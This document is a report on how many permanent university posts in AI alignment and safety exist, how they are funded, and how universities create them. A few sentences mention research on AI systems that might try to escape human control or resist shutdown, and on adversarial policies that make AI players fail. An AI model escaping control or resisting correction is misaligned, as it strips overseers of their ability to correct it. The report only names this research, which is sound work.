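# Permanent university posts in AI alignment and safety since 2016: their number, growth and staying power

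## What a permanent academic post is, and where AI safety stood in 2016

AI safety is research that aims to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing serious harm. Many of the people who do it work for companies that build AI, and the rest work for nonprofits, government institutes and universities. At universities, doctoral students and postdocs (researchers with a doctorate on contracts of a few years) do much of the daily work. A smaller group of professors with permanent posts supervises the students, teaches the courses and can work on one problem for decades. In 2016 very few professors worked mainly on AI safety. There are more today, though no official body counts them. Whether their posts would survive several years of scarce funding depends first on how universities employ and pay professors.

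### Tenure and the faculty line

*Tenure*, by the American Association of University Professors (AAUP), which has developed standards for academic employment in the United States since 1915, defines a tenured appointment as an indefinite one that a university can end only for cause or in extraordinary circumstances, such as a severe budget crisis or the closure of a programme. Its main purpose is academic freedom, since a professor who fears dismissal over a finding may not publish it. *The CS Assistant Professor Handbook*, written for newcomers by a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, gives two practical reasons as well. Hard problems can take years and may come to nothing, so few people would attempt them under frequent review. Job security also makes up for some of the pay that computer scientists give up by staying out of industry. About 21 percent of American academics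 have tenure.

Most professors reach a permanent post through the tenure track, a fixed probation that ends in a decision for or against a permanent job. Academe Blog's *Academic Due Process for Non-Tenure-Track Full-Time Faculty Members* (2015) quotes the "normal maximum of seven years" set by the 1940 Statement of Principles, which the AAUP wrote with an association of colleges. Universities follow this limit loosely, and probation lasts six years at the University of Texas at Austin and ten at Carnegie Mellon. At the University of California, which includes Berkeley, assistant professors work on two-year terms. Under UCLA's rules, the *Regular Professor Series*, they get tenure when they are promoted to associate professor and have to leave if they have not been promoted after eight years.

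When a professor leaves, the job usually stays in the budget. Administrators call it a faculty line, meaning a budgeted professorship that a department may refill when it falls vacant. (University of California staff call it an FTE, after "full-time equivalent", the unit for one person's full working time.) However, a department is not guaranteed to keep a vacant line. Under Marquette University's *Policy on Vacated Permanent Faculty and Staff Lines*, the line passes to the provost, the university's chief academic officer, and the dean has to justify in detail why the college should get it back. UC Santa Barbara's *Retention of Academic FTE* requires a department to set out its programme needs and five years of workload before it can keep the position. Neither procedure ties the line to the last holder's subject, so a department could replace a retiring AI safety professor with a specialist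 in databases.

Permanent academic posts are more secure in some countries than in others. Britain ended tenure for new academic appointments in the late 1980s, so a university there can make a "permanent" lecturer redundant, whereas most German professors are civil servants for life.

Even in the United States, tenure does not guarantee a job. AAUP's *The Role of the Faculty in Conditions of Financial Exigency* describes cuts at two universities. In 2010 the University of Nevada, Reno closed 23 degree programmes and released dozens of faculty members, nearly twenty of them tenured. At the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, after massive cuts in state money, the president eliminated more than three hundred positions and eighteen degree programmes, but laid off no tenured professors and spared most of those on the tenure track.

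### One professor's pay

Hard money is pay from the university's own budget. Soft money comes from outside, mostly from grants, and ends when they end. The University of Louisville's *Soft Money* (1976), a policy still in force, counts state appropriations, tuition and certain income from endowments as hard, and gifts, grants and contracts as soft. Louisville requires permanent hard funding for every tenured and tenure-track post created since the late 1970s.

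An assistant professor of computer science at Berkeley is paid on a salary scale shared by all University of California campuses, though campuses may pay above it. On the university's *Faculty--Ladder Ranks--Business/Economics/Engineering Academic Year Salary Scale*, the third of six steps for an assistant professor has paid $122,100 since October 2026. This salary covers nine months of work but is paid in twelve monthly cheques of $10,175. Professors are formally off duty in summer, and usually supplement their salary by doing summer work paid from grants or other research funds. UC Davis' *Summer Compensation* caps this extra pay at three-ninths of the annual salary. At this step the maximum is $40,700, which would bring the year's pay to $162,800.

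A professor without a grant gets the $122,100 and generally does research all summer anyway. The Texas handbook calls this three months of labour that universities do not explicitly pay for, but notes that some professors regard the nine-month salary as a full year's pay and the summer money as a bonus.

The National Science Foundation (NSF), a main public funder of American computer science, limits a senior researcher to two months' salary a year across all its grants unless it approves more, according to Northern Illinois University's *National Science Foundation*. For the Berkeley professor, two months come to about $27,100, and pay for the third summer month has to come from another funder. Iowa State University's *Effort Reporting Requirements* (2023) reproduces the agency's reasoning that research is a normal part of a professor's job, so the regular salary already covers research time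 during term. An NSF grant therefore adds to a university salary but cannot easily replace it.

The research group depends on grants far more than the professor does. The professor has to raise the money for doctoral students, postdocs and much of the computing, and according to the handbook, the NSF funds only about 26 percent of the proposals it receives. If every grant ended at once, the Berkeley professor would keep the job, the teaching and three-quarters of the full year's pay, but would struggle to keep the research group.

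Grants can also pay for professors' research time during the teaching term. UCLA permits temporary transfers of a professor's salary to outside funds, and Louisville allows similar switches within a year, after which the salary normally returns to the university's budget. A donor can therefore pay for a professor to teach less and do more safety research without affecting the permanent post.

The nine-month arrangement is common in computer science but not universal. *Professional Development*, careers advice from the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology, describes nine-month pay as largely guaranteed and treats medical schools as a separate case. The guaranteed share of a tenure-track salary can vary widely even within one university. The UW Graduate School's *Debunking myths about tenure-track positions* puts it at as little as 10 percent in some University of Washington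 departments and around 75 percent in others, and professors have to find the rest from grants, extra teaching or clinical work.

### Alignment, robustness and AI governance

Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers and users intend. Effective Thesis' *Human-aligned artificial intelligence*, a guide for students looking for a research topic, describes it as the question of how people can ensure that AI systems act according to human values.

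Robustness means keeping a system's behaviour reliable under attack or in unfamiliar conditions. Adam Gleave, a doctoral student at Berkeley from 2017 to 2023, showed that an opponent can make a capable system fail simply by acting strangely. According to *Our People*, the staff page of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, he demonstrated "adversarial policies", ways of playing that look almost random but still cause the other player to fail.

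AI governance is research on the laws, institutions and policies that control how people build and use AI. Michael Cohen, whom the same page lists as a postdoc, has worked on what regulation could prevent advanced artificial agents from causing human extinction.

The boundaries between these areas are loose. Cohen also designs agents that would not try to escape human control, which is alignment work. Ben Plaut, another postdoc at the centre, studies how models handle unfamiliar inputs. He thinks many safety failures are failures to handle such inputs, so in his view much robustness research is fully safety research. Other computer scientists study robustness with no interest in catastrophe, and the total number of AI safety professors depends heavily on whether they are counted.

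### The field in 2016

According to *Timeline of AI safety*, AI safety work had close ties to transhumanism, the movement to improve human beings through technology, until about 2013 and relied on a few donors such as Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn. It then began to enter the mainstream. In January 2015 Elon Musk put $10 million into a grants programme for safety research. In June 2016 researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which presented the risk of accidents as a set of ordinary machine learning problems.

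The academic jobs that came with the new money were mostly short. In spring 2015 Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom directed, advertised a two-year postdoc in AI safety in *The Future of Humanity Institute is hiring*. The Future of Life Institute's *The Future of Humanity Institute is Hiring* listed further Oxford research fellowships, with applications due on 6 January 2016. In February 2016 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, reported a $75,000 grant for a postdoc to work with the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell on corrigibility, the property of an AI system that lets people correct it or shut it down.

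A larger commitment came from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity, which gave £10 million for a Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Cambridge led it, with branches at Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *New Leverhulme Centre on the Future of AI*, announced at least ten or so postdoc positions and ten years of funding, which is long for a grant. He hoped this would let talented people expect lasting careers in the subject, though the positions he announced were temporary.

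Qualified people were scarce. Lifeboat Foundation's *If you’re an “AI safety lurker,” now would be a good time*, an undated repost that refers to the same run of vacancies at Oxford, Cambridge, Imperial and Berkeley, says there was no "long-term AI safety" graduate programme anywhere in the world. It also says Oxford had already advertised one position a second time because the first round produced no suitable candidate. *AI strategy and policy research positions at FHI (deadline Jan 6)*, on the mathematician Andrew Critch's website, suggested that hardly anyone applied because each person with the right abilities assumed somebody else would do the job better. Both texts were recruiting appeals and had reason to stress the shortage, but the repeated advertisement is stronger evidence of it. Universities train specialists when professors take on students in a subject, and hardly any professors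 were doing so in AI safety.

On 29 August 2016 the Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016) at Berkeley announced its first grant, $5,555,550 over five years from the Open Philanthropy Project, an American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. Russell, co-author of the standard textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, led the new centre. Conn (2016), in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*, described its focus as value alignment, which means training AI systems to work out what a person really wants instead of relying only on goals that programmers write in at the start. One method was inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers goals from observed behaviour.

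Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016) lists seven professors alongside Russell. Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan taught computer science at Berkeley, and Tom Griffiths taught psychology and cognitive science there. Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern were at Cornell, and Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja were at Michigan. Dragan was the only assistant professor among them. All eight held faculty posts before the grant arrived. Open Philanthropy justified the grant as a way to draw in new researchers and free more of the existing ones' time, and did not mention a new professorship. Not all eight worked mainly on safety. Wellman, for instance, mainly studied computational markets and game theory. Counting all eight as AI safety professors would overstate the size of the field in 2016 several times over.

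Russell was the clear case. Open Philanthropy wrote that he seemed more focused on reducing the risks of advanced AI than any comparably senior mainstream academic it knew of. It was justifying a grant and may have been flattering him, but it had been looking for such people and had good reason to name others.

The centre also had few sources of money. The grant came to about $1.1 million a year. Russell thought a fully funded centre could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and roughly $7 million a year later on, so the grant would cover only about a sixth of the eventual budget. He also had around $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies; $280,000 from DARPA, the US military's research agency; and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust. Most of this money was already committed. He had applied to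 the NSF for $7 million to $10 million over ten years, but Open Philanthropy knew of no other funder likely to give a substantial sum soon. It estimated a 50% chance that in two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation with one or more of its technical advisers.

Some of the early staff came on loan. MIRI (2017) reported that its research fellow Critch had begun a two-year stint at the centre to help launch the centre's research.

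### Why permanence matters

The first Berkeley grant covered five years, to 2021. Russell's salary as a professor did not depend on its renewal, while a postdoc on the same grant would have needed new money or a new job. In University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Ask a PI* (2025), Chad Vezina says that a lead researcher may have to leave academia after a lapse in funding, and that the risk is greatest for people whose salaries depend on outside grants. Under Louisville's rules, the dean and the academic vice president review a non-tenurable position when its outside funding ends.

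Louisville will treat a faculty position that began on soft money as tenurable if its duties have become an integral part of the regular academic programme, it serves the university's mission, and hard money can cover the full salary and benefits. In this way, a donor can fund the first few years of a thirty-year career, with the university agreeing in advance to take over the cost. The donor can then lose interest or run out of money without ending the job.

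A professor can also lose interest in AI safety, since tenure protects the freedom to change subject. But one who stays in the field can keep teaching it, supervising any students the department will support, and applying for grants without depending on them for a salary.

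## How many permanent AI safety faculty there are

Universities record who holds their permanent posts but not which of those people work on AI safety, because AI safety is neither a department nor a job title. Any total therefore has to come from lists that nonprofits and volunteers made for other purposes, and it depends on the rule for who counts.

A strict count includes only people who meet three conditions. First, they hold a tenured or tenure-track post, or the nearest equivalent in a country without tenure. This excludes postdocs, visiting professors and most research professors, whose pay usually comes from grants. Second, they still work in the post, rather than having moved elsewhere or gone on long leave to a company. Third, their main research is alignment, robustness or AI governance.

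The number of faculty counted at Stanford depends heavily on the counting rule. The Stanford Center for AI Safety has three faculty directors. Clark Barrett is a "Professor (Research)" of computer science, a title outside Stanford's tenure line. Grace Gao and Mykel Kochenderfer are associate professors of aeronautics and astronautics. A count that required permanence and took safety to mean alignment alone would probably include none of them. If safety also covers robustness, and research on reliable autonomous systems counts as robustness, the count includes Gao and Kochenderfer. Dropping the permanence requirement as well would add Barrett. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (Stephen McAleese, 2025), which estimated the size of the whole field, including students and staff, put the centre at 20 full-time equivalents (FTEs).

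### Who counts as a safety researcher

Focus causes the most disagreement, partly because researchers choose their own labels. *AI safety technical research*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, points out that much of the relevant work in universities isn't labeled as existential-risk research. Its examples include interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs, and adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. A professor who has studied adversarial examples for ten years might pass the focus test if it is based on the content of the work but fail if it is based on self-description.

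A larger dispute concerns AI ethics, the study of bias, unfairness and other harms that AI systems already cause. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) dates both fields to the mid-2010s, when organisations were putting AI systems into practical use. Safety researchers started from alignment and system safety, while ethics researchers gathered around principles such as fairness, transparency and accountability. Two of the ethics researchers' own conferences became prominent. The paper also cites Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who describe four ways the groups deal with each other: fighting, ignoring each other, working side by side without mixing, and trying to build bridges.

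Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe the main criticism of each field. Some critics argue that safety research diverts money and talent from helping people whom AI systems already harm to preventing unlikely catastrophes, while others argue that ethics researchers' calls for justice or inclusion are too vague for engineers to build into a model. Roytburg and Miller think the two fields need each other, and note that some of their problems nearly coincide. For example, ethics researchers who want transparency and safety researchers who want interpretability are both trying to see inside opaque models.

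The study also measured how much the groups collaborate. It collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025, kept those that matched a list of safety or ethics keywords, and used a language model to check that each was relevant. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 percent of collaborations were within one group.

Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 1,233 wrote only on safety, 1,003 only on ethics, and 2,328 on a mixture of the two. Counting everyone with a mixed record as a safety author would nearly triple the safety total, from 1,233 to 3,561. These figures exaggerate the overlap, because a single ethics keyword in one abstract is enough to class a safety author as mixed. Many of these authors are also students or company researchers, so these counts are a poor guide to the number of professors. But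 they do suggest that the treatment of borderline cases could change a total more than almost anything else.

Other researchers have defined the field differently. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) defined it partly by employer. Its collection of safety research includes papers from 35 organisations, among them Anthropic, Meta, MIRI and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, and from individual researchers identified in an earlier survey. This method can easily miss a professor who works alone at a university with no safety centre. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of 69,290 papers from ten conferences, examined whether abstracts describe harm to people, including harm to Black communities, in the language of safety or of ethics. Under this approach, two professors who study the same harm could be placed in different fields because their abstracts use different words.

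There is good reason to exclude professors who work only on ethics when judging how AI safety would fare if funding fell. The field would depend on people who kept supervising students in it, and a professor who has never worked with a safety researcher is unlikely to start when money is short. Professors with a mixed record are harder to classify, and doing so would require reading their papers.

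### Three sources

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Community* is a public list of researchers with a section for faculty. That section had 34 names in April 2024 and 64 in November 2026. The 64 people work at 49 institutions in ten countries, all in Europe, North America and Australia.

People apply to join, and the Future of Life Institute reviews applications three times a year. Members can get up to $3,000 a year for travel, and faculty members can also get funding for their students and postdocs through the institute's Vitalik Buterin Fellowships. One of these pays $80,000 a year at American, British and Canadian universities, according to the institute. A professor with a moderate interest in safety and few grants therefore has more reason to apply than a safety specialist with plenty of money. The institute states its political position on the same page, that companies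 are building frontier AI in an unsafe and unaccountable way, and some academics may not want their names beside it.

Not everyone in the faculty section of the Future of Life Institute's list has a permanent post. Seven of the 64 have titles that normally fall outside the tenure track: three research professors, a visiting professor, a senior researcher, a research group leader, and a lecturer at an astronomical observatory in Germany. Three more have no title, which leaves 54 with an ordinary professorial title. The most recent addition is the senior researcher, Fazl Barez of Oxford, who was in the section for other researchers in 2024. The faculty section had 63 members in September 2026, before he joined it.

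The list is also out of date in places, evidently because the Future of Life Institute adds people more readily than it removes them. All 34 people it counted as faculty in April 2024 were still listed in November 2026. It would be surprising if none of them had left academia in those 31 months, given how hard AI companies recruit. Samuel Bowman, for instance, still appears as an assistant professor at New York University (NYU), although McAleese's table gives 2024 as the year his research group there closed.

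80,000 Hours compiled *Potential PhD Supervisors, AI Alignment / Safety*, an undated table of 58 people, to help students find a supervisor. It lists people under seven research areas, including 13 in truthful and honest AI, 11 in interpretability and four in machine learning security. Each entry has a name, a university and a profile link. The table has a feedback form for corrections but no stated criteria for inclusion.

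The table sets a loose standard for how much someone must focus on safety, because students looking for a supervisor benefit from a wide choice. It includes Michael Wellman of Michigan, whose main subject in 2016 was not safety, and David Blei of Columbia, a statistician best known for methods of finding topics in large collections of text. One of the 58 people listed, Peter Clark, is at the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit research institute in Seattle that has no professors. The table gives no job titles, so readers cannot tell from it who is a tenured professor and who is a research fellow.

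Arkose, a nonprofit that approached experienced machine learning researchers about safety work, kept another directory, a database of professionals in the field. *Learn more context on large-scale risks from advanced AI* (2025) directed readers to a version that showed only professors with open positions. Arkose has since announced in *Arkose is closing* that it is shutting down, so the database may not last. Such lists depend on small organisations with uncertain funding, and they soon become misleading if nobody maintains them.

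McAleese counted by organisation instead of by individual. He searched for groups working on AI safety with Google Search and the AI tool Gemini Deep Research, then used their websites to estimate how many people worked on safety at each. He estimated about 1,100 FTEs in 2025, up from 400 in 2022. About 600 of the 2025 total were in technical work and 500 in governance, policy and advocacy. The unrounded technical figure is 604, corrected from 620 because he had entered one organisation twice.

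Sixteen of the active technical groups in his table are at universities, and they total 131 FTEs, or about 22 percent of the 604. Including a seventeenth, a research group in Prague, would bring the total to 136. Thirteen of the sixteen groups are named after a single professor and average about seven FTEs each, so most of their members must be students and postdocs. The other three are the Berkeley and Stanford centres and a student team at Harvard. The 131 FTEs probably include around 20 professors.

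When McAleese posted the estimate on the Effective Altruism Forum, a member of the Berkeley centre objected that it really counted people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations. The member said the estimate left out academics who work more or less entirely on safety without using the label, as well as many Chinese groups, including some that do use it. The member also estimated that Berkeley had 18 full-time-equivalent technical staff, compared with McAleese's figure of 10.

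McAleese agreed that he had counted people at safety organisations as a proxy for the size of the field. He said this method would miss, for example, a researcher who splits the week between general work on language models and new alignment methods. He said he might add an "other" category and asked for the names of missing groups. His technical entries include only one Chinese university group, Yaodong Yang's at Peking University, and neither of the two lists of individuals includes anyone at a Chinese university. These sources therefore cannot show how many Chinese safety professors there are.

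McAleese's governance figures, by contrast, are probably too high. He counted 25 FTEs at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, but a researcher there replied that the centre covers a very broad range of ethics and humanities topics, and that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant to the governance of highly advanced AI. This correction alone would remove about 19 of the 53 FTEs in his four university governance groups.

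The three sources give a rough idea of how the total changes as the tests for inclusion are dropped. The two lists of individuals have 19 names in common, so they contain 64 + 58 − 19 = 103 different people. McAleese's table adds Yang and Shi Feng of George Washington University, for a total of 105. Appearing in at least two of the three sources is a crude proxy for focus, since it means at least two compilers independently considered the person to be working on safety.

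| Tests applied | How the sources can apply them | People |
|---|---|---|
| Permanence, presence and focus | Named in at least two sources, without Bowman | 21 |
| Permanence and focus | Named in at least two sources | 22 |
| Permanence only | Named in any source, without eight people whose posts are plainly outside the tenure track | 97 |
| None | Named in any source | 105 |

Dropping the focus test more than quadruples the total, and dropping the others hardly changes it. The figure of 21 leaves out Yang, who leads a safety group but appears in only one source. Checking each professor's own page would probably remove several more people, since Bowman is the only one of the 22 whose absence shows up in the sources.

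Whether posts are permanent would matter much more if the count included whole research groups, because the sixteen university groups alone have more people than both lists of individuals combined.

### Estimating the people on neither list

The lists leave people out, and a standard method called capture-recapture can estimate how many. Biologists use it to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then later catch a second batch. If 30 percent of the second batch have marks, the first catch was probably about 30 percent of all the fish. The method also works with lists of names.

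Here the 80,000 Hours table is the first catch, with 58 people marked. The Future of Life Institute's list of November 2026 is the second catch, with 64 people. After matching different spellings and forms of the same person's name, 19 of the 64 are also in the first catch, or about 30 percent. The 58 people should then be about 30 percent of the total:

total ≈ 58 × 64 / 19 ≈ 195

That would mean about 90 more professors on neither list. The usual correction for small samples lowers the estimated total slightly, to 191, with a 95 percent range from about 135 to 246. But this range accounts only for chance in who was listed. The method also assumes that the population stays the same between the two lists, that everyone is equally likely to be listed, and that being on one list has no effect on being on the other. None of these assumptions holds for professors.

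Differences in prominence make the estimate too low. Stuart Russell would be on almost any list of AI safety professors, while an assistant professor at a little-known university might be on none. Well-known people increase the overlap between lists, and the more two lists overlap, the lower the estimated total.

The lists' different purposes push the estimate up. 80,000 Hours was looking for people who could supervise technical doctorates. The Future of Life Institute lists anyone whose application succeeds, including philosophers and a specialist in human factors, who had little chance of appearing in the 80,000 Hours table. Including them reduces the overlap between the lists, and a smaller overlap produces a higher estimate.

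The estimate also depends on the dates of the lists. Of the 34 faculty members on the Future of Life list in April 2024, 17 are also in the 80,000 Hours table, and the same calculation gives 58 × 34 / 17 = 116. Only two of the 30 people who have joined since are in the table, which raises the estimate to 195.

Some of this rise could be real growth, since several of the new members are early-career assistant professors. But Elad Hazan of Princeton and Philip Torr of Oxford also joined after April 2024, and both had been professors for more than a decade, so the institute may simply be adding members who were already in the field.

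Of the thirteen professors McAleese names, ten are in the 80,000 Hours table and nine are on the Future of Life list. Pairing his names with each list in turn gives estimated totals of about 75 and 92, less than half of 195. The three estimates would be much closer together if all three sources were random samples of one population, but professors who lead a recognised safety group appear on most lists, so estimates that start from them come out low.

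The figure of 195 therefore estimates how many people might plausibly appear on lists like these, which test loosely for focus and hardly at all for presence. It does not estimate how many permanent professors work mainly on safety. If between a third and a half of the 97 people in the table above pass the focus test, the strict total among them is about 30 to 50. Adding an equal number of unlisted people would raise it to about 60 to 100. All of the evidence is consistent with a strict worldwide total between 30 and 100, and I would not trust a narrower range.

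The pool of possible recruits is much larger. When the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, offered grants for alignment research, it received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, whereas the Future of Life list covers 49 institutions in ten countries. The institute funded 60 projects. Many of the applicants were probably specialists in other fields who would work on alignment if funded, so they would not pass the focus test today.

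### Growth since 2016

The Future of Life list grew from 34 to 64 names in 31 months, or about 28 percent a year. This is a poor measure of how fast universities were hiring, because professors join the list by applying, however long ago they were hired, and the list hardly ever shrinks.

McAleese estimated growth over a longer period by fitting curves to the size of the field in each year from 2010 to 2025. Technical organisations grew by 24 percent a year and technical FTEs by 21 percent, while non-technical organisations and FTEs each grew by roughly 30 percent. He also found over 300 researchers on Google Scholar who described their field as AI governance, up from 45 in 2022.

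The early years in these curves are unreliable because McAleese gave each organisation its present size in every year since its founding. For example, he counted 30 safety FTEs at Google DeepMind in both 2010 and 2025. One reader who remembered the field in 2015 thought that at most 30 people were then working on existential risk from AI, and McAleese agreed that his own figure of about 50 was too high. Another reader pointed out that McAleese's estimate of technical researchers in 2016 had risen from under 50 in the 2022 version to over 100 in the new one. It rose partly because he had found more organisations and partly because the 2022 version had assumed that each group started with one person and grew steadily.

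Inflated early figures make growth look slower than it was. Groups that closed years ago are easy to overlook, and leaving them out lowers the early figures, which makes growth look faster.

McAleese's method counts four university groups in 2016, with 35 FTEs, excluding Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in 2024. Two of the four, under Jacob Steinhardt and David Krueger, account for 24 of the FTEs, though both men were still doctoral students in 2016. The other two are Russell's centre at Berkeley and Roman Yampolskiy at Louisville, a one-person entry dating from 2011.

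In 2016, Russell and Yampolskiy were the clear cases of permanent professors whose main interest was AI safety, though there may have been a few others whom nobody has listed. By April 2024, 17 people were on both the Future of Life list and the 80,000 Hours table, assuming the undated table is from about then. The strict total in late 2026 is probably at least 30. The number has therefore grown roughly tenfold in ten years, or about 25 percent a year, but the starting figure is so small that one or two more professors in 2016 would change this rate considerably.

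How the number grew between those dates is much less certain. Twelve of McAleese's sixteen university groups have founding dates of 2018 or later, including five from 2022, which suggests that most of the growth came late. But a group's founding date doesn't show when its faculty were hired. Max Tegmark, whose group is dated 2022, had by then been a professor of physics at MIT for many years. The sources do not separate new posts from existing professors who changed subject. They also cannot show how many people left, because a professor who joined the field in 2018 and took a company job in 2021 would probably not appear in any of them.

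## How a university creates and fills an AI safety post

Some AI safety professors already had permanent posts when they took up the subject, and did not need permission to change topics. Others were working on safety before they applied for a faculty job. Before a university can hire one of them, a dean or provost must approve a faculty position, a department must accept the field, and the candidate must take the job. Several years later, the university must decide whether to give the new professor tenure.

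### From an open line to a tenure decision

Senior administrators decide whether to create a post. Harvard froze faculty and staff hiring in March 2025. A year later its dean of science, David Johnston, told his department chairs that a themed proposal was "our only opportunity to actually get FTEs in the door" over the next year. *Harvard Science Division Launches Five AI-Related Faculty Searches* (Gerstein and Mahajan, 2026) describes how he won the posts. He had to submit one list of about five positions with a coherent intellectual theme and some connection to undergraduate teaching. He chose scientists who push AI tools to their limits in their own fields, because Harvard's leaders were already promoting AI in research and he expected that to help. He got authorisation for 5.5 searches, and the Faculty of Arts and Sciences will pay for them.

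None of the searches is for AI safety. Two are in statistics and AI, and the others are in the life sciences, quantum science and landscape ecology. The statistics advertisements come closest. They mention "trustworthy AI-enabled discovery", which seems to mean science whose AI-assisted results other scientists can rely on. Harvard's computer scientists belong to a separate engineering school, which advertised its own post for someone "bridging AI with other areas of Computer Science". Safety could have been the theme only if a dean had thought it the best pitch for all of the sciences at once.

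Some Harvard professors disliked the plan. The astronomer Avi Loeb thought the university should wait a few years before hiring many people in AI, because appointments are long and the technology changes quickly. The same concern could apply to hiring a specialist in today's safety methods, although tenure leaves professors free to follow a problem as it changes.

In a normal year the department's own professors choose the field for a new hire, usually after some argument about which subjects they lack. A vacant post need not stay in the same subject, as the rules at Marquette and UC Santa Barbara show, so every subject needs someone to argue for it. There are perhaps 30 to 100 safety professors in the world, so most departments have nobody to argue for safety. But most safety candidates are also machine learning researchers and can apply for posts in that field.

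The advertisement then narrows the pool of applicants. Binghamton University's *Tenure-Track Assistant/Associate Professor AI and Society*, for a post starting in September 2026, required a doctorate in computer science or a related field and a research record. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who works outside universities, notes in a comment on *The role of academia in AI Safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, that people without such credentials are badly placed to work in academia. Binghamton also warned that it might not sponsor an H-1B, the usual American work visa for skilled foreigners, which could put off many applicants. In 2025, 64 of the 246 new assistant professors counted in the Computing Research Association's survey of North American computing departments were nonresidents, according to its *Faculty Growth & Attrition*.

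A department that chooses a candidate may still be turned down. In the CRA survey, 101 departments, mostly American, ran 388 searches for assistant professors in 2025 and filled 303 (78 percent). They filled 31 of 43 searches for full professors and 26 of 46 for associate professors. Across all types of job, departments gave 98 reasons for leaving a post unfilled. The most common, given 45 times, was that candidates had turned down offers. In 21 cases, no applicant had met the department's goals. Seven cases were administrative, but this probably understates the effect of hiring freezes, since a department that could not search at all may have had nothing to report.

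If an AI safety researcher rejects an offer made in a general search, the department may give the post to its second choice, such as a specialist in computer graphics, who could hold it for decades. A search limited to safety will produce a safety professor or nobody.

The survey also recorded where 218 of the new assistant professors came from. The largest group, 82, were postdocs, and 74 came from other universities. Only 17 percent had just finished a doctorate. Grants fund most AI safety postdocs, so a cut in grants would also reduce the number of candidates for permanent posts a few years later.

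The new hire then serves a probationary period. Senior colleagues vote on tenure after reading letters from outside experts, and administrators confirm or overturn the vote. Both the colleagues and the experts want to see published papers, so few people can earn tenure through slow and risky research, although tenure protects such research. Another commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum essay argued that the need to publish pushes academics towards work they can do with present machine learning systems and subproblems they can finish quickly. The essay's author welcomed the pressure, because publishing forces researchers to solve concrete problems and brings them quick criticism. An assistant professor who studies attacks on current models will probably have an easier time than one who works on the theory of systems that don't exist yet.

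### Shrinking departments

AI safety now has to compete for posts in departments that have begun to shrink. The Computing Research Association followed 89 of them from 2020 to 2025. From 2024 to 2025, the number of assistant professors fell by 6.6 percent, associate professors by 1.1 percent and full professors by 5.4 percent. This was the first year in the series in which all three ranks shrank. The departments had 3,318 professors across these ranks in 2025, 12 percent more than in 2020 but about 160 fewer than in 2024. Most departures were retirements or moves to other universities.

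Departments expect to recover, and those that answered CRA's question about plans hoped to go from 1,475 assistant professors to 1,645 in a year, a rise of 11.5 percent. Such plans depend on deans and provosts approving the positions, which Harvard's science chairs could not safely count on in early 2025.

CRA does not count safety separately, so nobody knows how many of the 303 new assistant professors work on it. If one in fifty worked mainly on safety, the field would have gained about six people that year, enough to matter in a field this small.

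### Safety researchers in general posts

In an ordinary computer science search, the department hires the candidate who impresses it most within a broad area such as machine learning. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) hired Dylan Hadfield-Menell this way. He wrote his doctorate on value alignment in Stuart Russell's circle at Berkeley, and in 2021 became an assistant professor in MIT's department of electrical engineering and computer science.

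The University of Toronto gained an AI safety professor without having to create a safety post, because David Duvenaud was already a professor there when he took up the subject. He now works on risks from future AI systems. He previously held a public research chair in generative models, the kind of AI that produces text or images, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Who We Are*.

This route is the most secure for the individual because it does not depend on a donor's continued interest, but it does not guarantee that a successor will work in the same subject.

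### Themed and group hires

A themed search limits applicants to a topic, which is usually wider than safety. Binghamton's "AI and Society" advertisement named five areas: AI safety and trustworthiness (covering robust and secure AI systems), online harms, misinformation, the social effects of AI, and machine learning for social media. A specialist in hate speech was therefore as eligible as a specialist in adversarial attacks.

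"Trustworthy AI" is a common heading for job adverts and gives safety researchers better odds, though they still compete with specialists in subjects such as privacy and fairness. *Tenure-Track Assistant Professor in Trustworthy AI* advertises one post in an information systems department at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, starting in August 2027.

Some universities hire a whole group around a theme. *ICDS announces 26 co-hires in support of AI initiatives* (McIlwain, 2026) describes 26 appointments through a computing institute at Penn State University, part of the institute's multi-year programme with the provost. Each new professor belongs to both the institute and a home department or campus. Shared appointments can help a subject that no single department would hire for, as is often the case with AI safety. But Penn State's next round is for AI and materials, AI and health,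 and the foundations of AI, so a safety researcher would have to apply under foundations.

Rice University in Houston has the biggest plan of the three. It intends to recruit 75 professors across its disciplines, build a new facility and add AI courses, according to Newsroom America's *Rice University Launches Universitywide AI Initiative With 75 Faculty Hires* (2026). Rice says it wants to lead in "responsible AI", a phrase that can include safety, but it did not say how many of the posts, if any, would be in safety.

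Harvard, Penn State and Rice together announced 106 searches and appointments in AI, none of them reserved for safety. Some of the people they hire may work on it anyway. But most professors hired in an AI boom build AI or apply it to other fields, and a university can spend heavily on AI without adding anyone who studies its risks.

### Chairs that donors pay for

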